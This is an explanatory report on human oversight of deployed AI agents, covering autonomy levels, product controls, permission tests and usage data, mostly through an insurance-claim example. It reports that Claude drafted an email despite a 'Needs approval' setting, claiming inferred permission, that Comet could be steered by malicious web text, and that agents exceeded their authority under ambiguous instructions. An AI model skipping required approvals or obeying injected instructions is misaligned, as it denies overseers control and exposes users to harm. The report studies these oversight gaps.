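# Human oversight of deployed AI agents and voluntary risk management

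## What agents, human oversight and voluntary risk management are

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, editing a file or sending a message, over several steps towards a goal. Human oversight means that people supervise such a system, normally with some authority to change what it does. Voluntary risk management covers the steps an organisation takes to identify, measure, reduce and monitor risk when no law requires it to. Except in uses that a law singles out, a company decides for itself how closely anyone supervises its agents.

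Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system that has tools. This definition is practical because each use of a tool (a tool call) leaves a record that researchers can count.

### The agent loop and the places where a person can stand

An AI agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs human input.

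Suppose an insurer gives an agent the goal of settling a household claim for a burst pipe. The agent chooses a tool, the policy database, and finds that the customer's policy covers water damage with a $250 deductible. It then opens the plumber's invoice for $1,900, subtracts the deductible, and instructs the payment system to send $1,650. Because the agent uses each result to choose its next step, a mistake carries into later steps. If it reads the invoice as $9,100, the payment, the letter to the customer and the entry in the accounts will all repeat the error.

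Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Oversight can be applied to each part. For example, the insurer could prevent the $9,100 mistake from costing anything by withholding the payment tool, without changing the model.

A person can oversee an agent at several points. The earliest is before the agent starts, by limiting what it may access or change. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and found that they imposed these limits through settings, written instructions and lists of forbidden actions. They also found developers drafting plans with the agent. Earlier research had largely missed this kind of supervision because it focused on catching errors during or after the work.

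Once the agent is running, a person may have to approve an action before the agent can take it, which is called having a human in the loop. The agent requests this approval by displaying an approval prompt. With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. After-the-fact review takes place once the work is finished.

Which of these is useful depends on what the agent is about to do. A reviewer can correct a wrong note in a claim file the next morning, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone by then. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for intervention in real time, with confirmation before high-impact steps and an undo function where engineers can build one. To limit cost, it adds that the software should work out which steps depend on the one awaiting approval and continue with the rest. The claims agent could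 hold the payment and request the missing photographs in the meantime.

### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that became a basis for regulation. For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs the agent to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

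The table applies Feng and colleagues' scale to the burst pipe claim. The user is the insurer's claims handler, and the model, tools and claim stay the same throughout.

| Level and user's role | How the claim proceeds | What the handler controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The handler plans and works the claim. On request, the agent summarises the plumber's report or suggests a policy clause to check. | All planning; the agent acts only when she calls on it or accepts a suggestion. |
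| 2. Collaborator | The two draft a plan and divide the work: the agent reads the invoices while she telephones the customer. | She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her what a ten-year-old carpet was worth. | She advises, requests changes and can pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over. |
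| 4. Approver | The agent settles the claim and contacts her only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to take an action on her list. | She approves or rejects, and sets the list beforehand. |
| 5. Observer | The agent assesses the claim, pays or refuses, and writes to the customer. | She can read the activity log and switch the agent off. |

A consultant has to form a judgement to answer an open question ("what was the carpet worth?"), whereas an approver can agree to a proposed answer ("pay $400 for the carpet?") without forming one. Feng and colleagues list this risk of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with the difficulty of telling which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For example, if the claims handler's list of actions that need approval contains only payments above $1,000, the agent will never ask her about a refusal, because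 a refusal involves no payment.

According to the paper, the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions are closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Paying household claims seems to fit neither exception.

The level is a design choice, so one insurer could run the same model at level 4 for burst-pipe claims and at level 1 for disputed injury claims. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside one by Morris and colleagues, which uses "consultant" and "collaborator" to describe the AI, whereas here those terms always describe the user.

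### When oversight is effective

An insurer can put a person in any of these roles and still have no working safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that scales of user roles leave out the mental effort each role demands.

What more does it take? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and arrive at four conditions:

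- Causal power: some action open to the overseer must really change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she must know enough to recognise the danger and to choose the action that averts it.
- Self-control: she must be able to act on her decision, which includes keeping her attention on a dull task.
- Fitting intentions: she must want to avert the danger.

A broken stop button gives an overseer no causal power, and neither do objections that the office routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". They concede that a different purpose, such as accountability, could lead to a different definition.

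Suppose the handler at level 4 receives 400 approval prompts in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If her screen shows the proposed sum without the invoice, she cannot find the misread figure. If she sees the invoice but has never learned how the policy treats water damage, she will catch the misread figure but not notice that the agent applied the wrong clause. If her bonus depends on the number of claims she closes, she may put speed ahead of careful review. Even without these problems, she may accept a wrong suggestion because it came from an automated system, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Oversight therefore requires knowledge, a view of the agent's work, time and the authority to stop it.

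Scholars and companies disagree about how much involvement this implies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people must be able to monitor agents in real time and override them, but admits that this is costly and can defeat the purpose of having an agent. Anthropic says nobody needs to approve every action as long as someone can intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from light requirements, but the figure of 72 seconds per claim is a fair argument for its position. The main question is whether people who no longer approve each step will notice when they need to intervene.

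An organisation can test whether its human oversight works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known errors into the stream of approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) would also measure the quality of the intervention, the time it took, the mental load and how well the organisation recovered. A company that skips such tests may still blame the overseer when an agent fails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* relays the legal scholar Fink's concern that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

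### Developer, deployer and user

A single party rarely has all the knowledge and authority needed to oversee an agent. The developer builds the model or the agent product, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it tasks. In the example, the developer is an AI company, the deployer is the insurer, and the user is the claims handler.

The developer can test the model before release, change its training and look for patterns across many customers, but it can see little of what any one customer does. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into a single session of work, and that a customer may have people checking the results later whom Anthropic never sees. The insurer sees the business process, including total payouts, complaints, staffing and who approved what. The handler sees the individual task, so she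 is the most likely to notice that a particular invoice is wrong, but the least likely to learn that the same misreading has occurred in forty other files. The policyholder, who bears the cost of a wrongful refusal, sees none of this.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of a meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes, divides duties accordingly in a companion report on agents. The report makes the agent's developer responsible for building the logging for audit records, and the deployer responsible for configuring it and protecting the logs from tampering. It also gives the deployer part of the responsibility for access rights whenever the agent runs in an environment that the developer does not control. Mitchell and colleagues find that, in practice, the burden falls almost entirely on users, who have the least influence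 over the design.

### The steps of risk management

Human oversight is one of ten principles in the Singapore companion report. The others include restricted access, audit records and the ability to interrupt an agent. Risk management is the wider, four-step process in which an organisation chooses among such measures.

The insurer first identifies what could go wrong. The agent might overpay, refuse a valid claim, disclose medical details, or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded document (prompt injection). The insurer then estimates how often each failure would happen and how much harm it would do, for instance by running the agent on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. If the agent gets one claim in 200 wrong and handles 40,000 claims a year, it makes 200 wrong decisions a year. The error rate does not measure how serious those decisions are, and they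 could range from overpaying for a carpet to leaving a family without a home.

The insurer then reduces the risk by removing tools, capping payments or adding approvals, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for an explicit go/no-go decision at this point. After launch, the insurer monitors the agent by reading logs, following complaints and counting successful appeals. It uses what it learns to update the list of possible failures. A new version of the model is a reason to repeat the process.

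### From free choice to compulsion

How much of this a company must do depends on the kind of rule it is under. An internal policy leaves it the most freedom. The insurer's managers may require a person to approve every payment above $1,000, then raise the threshold to $10,000 the next month without telling anyone. A public pledge lets outsiders compare what the company says with what it does, though the company still writes the pledge and can change it. The best-known pledges are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will manage severe risks as their models grow more capable.

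Technical standards are written by bodies outside the company. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Adoption is legally voluntary, but a large customer can make it a condition of a contract. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, while a company that uses its own method has to prove that it does. Full legal compulsion comes only from binding rules backed by penalties, such as the Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems.

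This range describes who decides, not how strict the rules are. An internal policy can require more than any statute, and a statute can require "human oversight" in such general terms that the company still chooses who watches, how often and with what power to intervene.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how companies supervise agents in practice comes from product documents, usage records, interviews and company surveys. Product documents show which controls a developer offers and which it switches on by default, but not whether customers leave them on. Usage records can show this when developers publish them, for example by counting how often people choose auto-approve, the setting that lets an agent act without approval prompts. The records don't show whether a person who clicked "approve" read the request. Interviews with people who build and use agents reveal more about their reasons,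 though the samples are usually small. Company surveys cover many industries, but they depend on what respondents know, or are willing to admit, about their own firms.

Experiments can test whether overseers catch errors, because the experimenter knows where the errors are, but it is unclear how closely laboratory conditions resemble ordinary work. Incident reports describe actual failures and how they happened, but they don't provide a failure rate because nobody reports uneventful runs. Legal texts set out what companies must do and where they have discretion. Audits of company commitments check whether developers kept their promises, as far as public information about their conduct allows.

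## What product documents say about autonomy and controls

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed survey of the controls that developers describe for their agents, and covers 30 products. The researchers collected what each developer had made public by 31 December 2025 in manuals, websites, demonstrations, research papers and company policies. Where they could, they also opened accounts and looked at the products' screens, but they ran no experiments. They published the Index in February 2026 and revised it in May.

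An AI-assisted search produced 95 candidates. To stay on the list, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help, change things on a computer as well as read them, and reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and it had to be publicly available for general work without programming. The general-work requirement excluded agents made for a single trade, such as software sold only for settling insurance claims, though an insurer could build a claims agent on some of the listed platforms.

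Twelve of the 30 products are chat assistants with tools, 5 work mainly by operating a browser, phone or desktop, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which a company builds agents for its own processes. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 entries in all, covering everything from price and legal ownership to approval prompts and safety tests. Each handled a fixed set of fields across all products, a colleague checked the entries, and the group settled 37 disagreements by discussion.

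Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent. The distinction matters because most developers did not help fill the gaps. Developers had four weeks to correct the draft entries. About 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments. If a company uses a safeguard it has never described in public, the Index probably omits it.

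In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), Casper and colleagues found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. That edition covered 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024, according to its *Further Details* page. The 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth and keeps only nine fields unchanged, so comparing the two editions' totals would not show whether developers have become more open.

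### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions per request and then wait, which gives the user a chance to check the work. Some products in the chat category go higher. Within one product, regular chat can be at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Claude Code, a coding agent that the Index lists under chat, ranges from level 1 to level 4, which it reaches when the user turns on auto-approve.

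Browser agents are at levels 4 to 5. The user hands over a task such as booking a trip, and the agent clicks and types on the websites to complete it. Staufer and colleagues single out Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use as products that give the user no way to take part once the task has started. The researchers were less certain on the AI Agent Index's *Comet* card, where they wrote that they could not tell whether Comet belonged at level 4 or 5 because they had not seen it ask for approval. According to the card, the user can pause or stop Comet at any time, but the user has little means of correcting it if it goes wrong.

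Agents on enterprise platforms often have more autonomy once deployed than while an employee is designing them. The design process is at levels 1 to 2. The employee lays out the steps, tools and limits on a visual canvas, sometimes with suggestions from an AI assistant. The deployed agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that carry out whole tasks with no human involvement in six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise.

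These agents can do so because they start without a request from anyone. The designer chooses a trigger, such as a new email or a change in a database, and the platform starts the agent whenever that event occurs. A claims handler who types a request into a chat assistant knows that a task is under way and roughly what the answer should look like. If a customer's email about a burst pipe starts the agent at three in the morning, nobody is waiting for the result, and perhaps nobody knows that the agent is running. The employee who set up the workflow made her decisions weeks before the email arrived. She could have added an approval step, but the claim would then wait until someone came to work, and the insurer would lose much of the benefit of the trigger.

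Staufer and colleagues rated each platform by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so an insurer may run a platform rated Level 5 at a much lower level.

### Approvals, stop buttons and activity logs

Developers tend to require approval only for actions where a mistake could be serious, but they differ on which actions those are. Three command-line tools for programmers ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or executing commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Asking only about logins and payments avoids the many prompts that asking about every file edit can produce, but an agent already signed in to the insurer's email could send a customer the wrong letter without needing approval.

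Five products offer a "watch mode", which puts a person on the loop for critical actions. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* card describes it as requiring the user to oversee sensitive tasks. This requires more of the user than an optional log does, although it cannot guarantee that the user pays attention.

The developers of 20 products describe a way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no such description for four products that act autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Those products may well have a stop button, but an employee who needs it quickly will not find instructions in the documentation. Some enterprise platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service. An insurer that saw its agent about to overpay a claim might then have to stop all its other agents as well.

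To use a stop button in time, someone has to notice the error early enough. Ten products show a detailed record of the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Six show a summary of the reasoning without the individual tool calls. From a summary, the claims handler might learn that the agent had checked the plumber's invoice, whereas a detailed record could show her that it read $1,900 as $9,100. For many enterprise platforms, which are the products most likely to run with nobody present, Staufer and colleagues could not establish from public documents whether a customer can follow individual runs at all.

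Enterprise developers also leave more of the technical protection to their customers. Consumer products typically come with limits on what their tools may do or with defences against prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found such limits for eight agents and such defences for seven. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms have instructions for adding guardrails but no description of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits how far a mistake can spread. An insurer that assumes its supplier has set up these protections may have neither guardrails nor a sandbox.

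### The missing safety information

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields in the Index, or 17%. For the eight fields on safety and evaluation, they found none in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. That share was higher for browser agents (60%) and enterprise platforms (66%), which can act with the least supervision, than for chat assistants (44%).

The count is slightly unfair to developers because one of the eight fields lists known incidents, and an empty entry may only mean that none have occurred. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight fields, and its incident entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign.

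Developers have disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there is no information about outside testing for 23. Nine products have published scores on capability benchmarks, often without safety results. Only four have a system card (a developer's report on its tests) that covers the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, buyers can find at best test results for the underlying model. Tests of a model that answers questions reveal little about how it behaves with a payment tool, a memory of earlier tasks and permission to continue without asking. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for 2025 puts 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, and only the four with system cards have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

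More companies publish general policies. Staufer and colleagues found a safety or trust framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for 15 of the 30 products and none for ten. Only one of the five products from companies incorporated in China had one, though Chinese developers may have unpublished policies. Certificates for data security and similar standards are more common, and only five products lack any. An insurer can learn little about supervision from either sort of document. A security certificate covers how a company protects data, and a company could have both a certificate and a frontier safety framework while its agent sends payments without asking anyone. Staufer and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that voluntary reporting is insufficient.

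### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues examine one product of each type more closely. The table combines their account with the Index's cards and describes the products as of the end of 2025.

| | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Comet (Perplexity) | Breeze Agents (HubSpot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat assistant | Browser agent | Enterprise platform |
| Autonomy level | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3 in design, 5 when an event starts the agent |
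| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | None observed | On by default at design; agents with automatic triggers can run without it |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time | No documented mechanism |
| Containment | Hosted virtual computer with limited network access from its terminal | None documented | Tools work mainly on the customer's internal data |
| Published safety testing | System card for the agent | No results found | A penetration test, without method or results |

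ChatGPT Agent has the most controls of the three, and its user can take over the work and hand it back. But it uses the same chat window for harmless questions and real transactions, so a user may not realise which requests will lead the agent to act. OpenAI builds both the model and the product, so it can in principle coordinate safety between them. Most makers of chat agents use another company's models and cannot do this.

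Responsibility for HubSpot Breeze is split between HubSpot, which cannot foresee every process in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer, which cannot inspect the underlying model. The restriction to internal data limits the harm an agent can do to outsiders, but an employee can still act on a wrong entry the agent has made in a customer record.

Comet's controls matter especially because it reads web pages that anyone may have written, and in 2025 security researchers showed that it could treat malicious text on a page as a command. A prompt before a purchase would give the user a last chance to notice such an attack, but the evidence conflicts on whether Comet shows such a prompt. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* (2025) reproduces a 14 November 2025 post in which Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that Comet was asking for permission to take on a task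 and to make transactions. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* adds that the agent pauses before logins and purchases. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that the new settings let users browse for themselves, let the agent act once, or let it act automatically from then on.

Srinivas wrote his post nearly seven weeks before the Index's cutoff date, yet the Index's card lists approval requirements as "Not applicable". In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI still warned, in *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, that Comet's default configuration allowed autonomous actions without approval gates. The Index's researchers may have looked at an earlier version, or Comet may ask for approval only in situations they did not encounter. The reports of new prompts rest on Perplexity's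 own announcement, and Adversa AI sells protection against the risks it describes. An independent test would show whether Comet asks for approval before making purchases.

HubSpot also changed its approvals in March 2026, according to Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026). It added a setting that lets administrators require review before an agent alters a customer record, or exempt certain kinds of change. Two insurers could therefore use the same product and manual while one reviews every change and the other exempts as many as it can. The other gaps seem to remain. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, also from August 2026, still describes agents that start automatically and need no approval for each run, and reports no way to stop a single running agent.

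### Tests of the controls themselves

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the agents' permission settings, which the Index's researchers had not done. In late May and early June 2026 they examined five agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode and Codex. Where a product allowed it, they granted access to an email account or a folder, gave the agent a task, repeated the task under each available setting, and withdrew the permission to see whether the agent lost access.

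The researchers found that the Claude chatbot did not always ask for approval when its settings required it. Users can set each type of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A user could prevent it only by blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but an auditor relying on the settings page would have recorded that a person approved every such action, when sometimes no one had.

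Once users had allowed Claude Cowork to read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it and could use it again if the user reopened them.

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no permissions to set and no way to approve or deny anything, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. But the Index's card for ChatGPT Agent lists approval at checkout and a watch mode. Both accounts may be correct, since opening a mailbox is not a purchase and OpenAI may have changed the product in the five months between them. Still, a buyer who read only that sensitive steps need approval could easily assume that the agent would ask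 before reading her email.

Codex's decision-making was the most transparent. A visible option, off by default, lets a language model review the agent's actions in place of the user. The option covers every tool in the session, so users cannot let the model approve file edits while approving commands themselves.

Michael and Roesner conclude from these cases that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they can neither inspect nor fully control. Constant prompts risk approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention because they have to answer so many. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Wang and colleagues reached a similar view after surveying 21 production systems, which suggests that the problem extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

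Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 alternative permission systems proposed in the research literature and found three recurring aims: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code that produces the same result every time. Such code could block any payment above $1,000, regardless of what a fraudster had written in an uploaded document. None of the proposals achieves all three aims. Most of the commercial products let users change their permissions later, an advantage that only six of the proposals clearly offer.

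Developers have been moving towards automated review. According to the Index, Claude Code users either answer approval prompts or turn on auto-approve. By July 2026, Michael and Roesner were describing an "auto mode" in which a language model decides whether to approve actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) describes coding agents that combine such review with reusable rules. It also cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems sometimes failed to catch agents exceeding their authority when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Ordinary instructions can also be ambiguous, as when a claims handler tells an agent to "sort out the Miller claim" without saying whether it may pay the claim.

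## What usage records show about supervision

Claude Code shows approval prompts by default, and Anthropic can count how many users turn them off. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents, based on two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026.

One source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The API has thousands of customers, so the sample covers many kinds of work. But the researchers saw each call in isolation and could not, for example, connect an insurer's payment to the invoice behind it. The other source was Claude Code, which Anthropic runs itself. There it could follow whole sessions and count approvals and interruptions, but people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming.

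### A million tool calls

Privacy rules prevented staff from reading customers' data, so Claude did the labelling. For each call, it had the customer's instructions to the agent and the conversation so far. It scored risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where a mistake could cause substantial harm. It also scored autonomy out of 10, with low scores for agents that follow explicit instructions and high scores for those that operate independently. These scores are unrelated to Feng and colleagues' five levels. Claude then judged how complex the task was, what safeguards the agent had and whether a person was involved.

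By these labels, 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. That leaves about 270,000 calls in the sample with no visible human involvement and about 200,000 from agents with no visible safeguard. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, were irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which could be a harmless reminder or a wrongful refusal of a claim. Anthropic does not report how many of the irreversible calls also had no human involved, which is probably the number an insurer would most want to know.

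"Human in the loop" also covers more here than required approval. When Anthropic's researchers checked some labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled human involvement as absent, but it sometimes labeled it as present when there was none. Many transcripts contain text from people who aren't steering the agent, such as a policyholder whose complaint is read by a claims agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But the labels also miss any checks that customers make later, so the true share of supervised calls could be higher or lower than 73%.

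Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most groups had low risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The highest risk score that Anthropic lists, 6.0, was for agents planting hidden code to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests, and it cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

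People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to allow more autonomy. Both explanations are plausible, but the lower involvement is still a concern if mistakes in complex work are also harder to spot.

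All these percentages describe calls, not agents or companies, so agents that take many steps count for more. Suppose ten companies each run one agent. A coding agent makes 91 supervised calls, and each of the other nine agents makes one unsupervised call. Humans would be involved in 91% of calls, although 90% of the agents had no supervision. The real distortion is unlikely to be this extreme. But software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent, so the 73% figure may be a poor guide to supervision in fields such as insurance.

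The sample is also limited to one provider's models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers a wider sample of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action tools", which change something, and estimated the use of each kind from download counts for 42,498 of the tools. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% in sixteen months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

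These data do not show who approves the actions. A company may download a tool and never use it, and an insurer's private payment tool would not appear in the data. Stein's figures suggest that agents can now do more things that somebody ought to supervise. They also confirm that programming tools dominate, with 90% of downloads.

### Auto-approve and interruptions

Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

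Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". If this is right, they direct their attention better than before, because they no longer spend it on harmless edits.

The same data could mean that control has weakened. With auto-approve on, the agent may delete a file before the user can react, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Many interruptions are also not meant to catch mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by likely reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.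 If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rise only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones.

It is also unclear how much control the new users had. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most requests may be sensible, or people may have stopped reading them. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. If so, a user who turns on auto-approve may be giving up very little control.

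Other differences between new and experienced users complicate the comparison. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users supervise. Claude Code's default settings make beginners more likely to approve actions one at a time. People who distrust the agent may also quit long before their 750th session, which would make auto-approve more common among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

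To separate the two readings, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty. It reports auto-approve and interruptions as separate trends, so a reader can't tell whether they occur in the same sessions. If experienced users mostly interrupt when auto-approve is on, they are probably watching. If they interrupt mainly in sessions where they still approve actions by hand, they may not be watching the auto-approved ones. It would also help to know how many of the agent's errors users stopped before any harm was done, and how many they discovered later or never.

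Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which software checks the agent's actions for destructive ones, such as mass deletion of files. Newer figures on auto-approve will need to separate sessions in this mode from those in which nothing checks the agent's actions.

### Longer turns and the agent's own questions

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. According to Anthropic, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. It has since fallen somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

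The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic thinks users were also gradually coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the two measurements are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate in a test without real consequences is also a weak argument for letting an agent use a payment system unsupervised.

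Turn length is a poor measure of supervision. A user who watches every step for 45 minutes and one who goes to lunch will have equally long turns if neither interrupts.

Claude Code sometimes pauses to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for these pauses. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to have the user choose between possible approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% because the request was vague or incomplete. Only 11% of the pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

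Such questions can reveal a problem the user hasn't noticed, but only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. An agent that confidently misreads $1,900 as $9,100 has no reason to ask about the invoice. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, but it did not measure how often either happens.

Users seem to control the goal more than the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. These users are probably the best able to recognise a mistake, but they have fewer natural pauses in which to look for one.

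### Human review of agent-written code

Programmers usually review work after the fact through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before someone merges it into the program. The website that hosts the code stores these reviews, so researchers outside the AI companies can count them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

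Human review did not keep pace with the total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues also found that the share in which a person wrote a review comment, rather than silently approving the change, fell from about 39% to 21%.

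The table converts the percentages into approximate counts, starting from 1,000 pull requests in early 2025 and assuming that the earlier percentages applied then.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |
| Total pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

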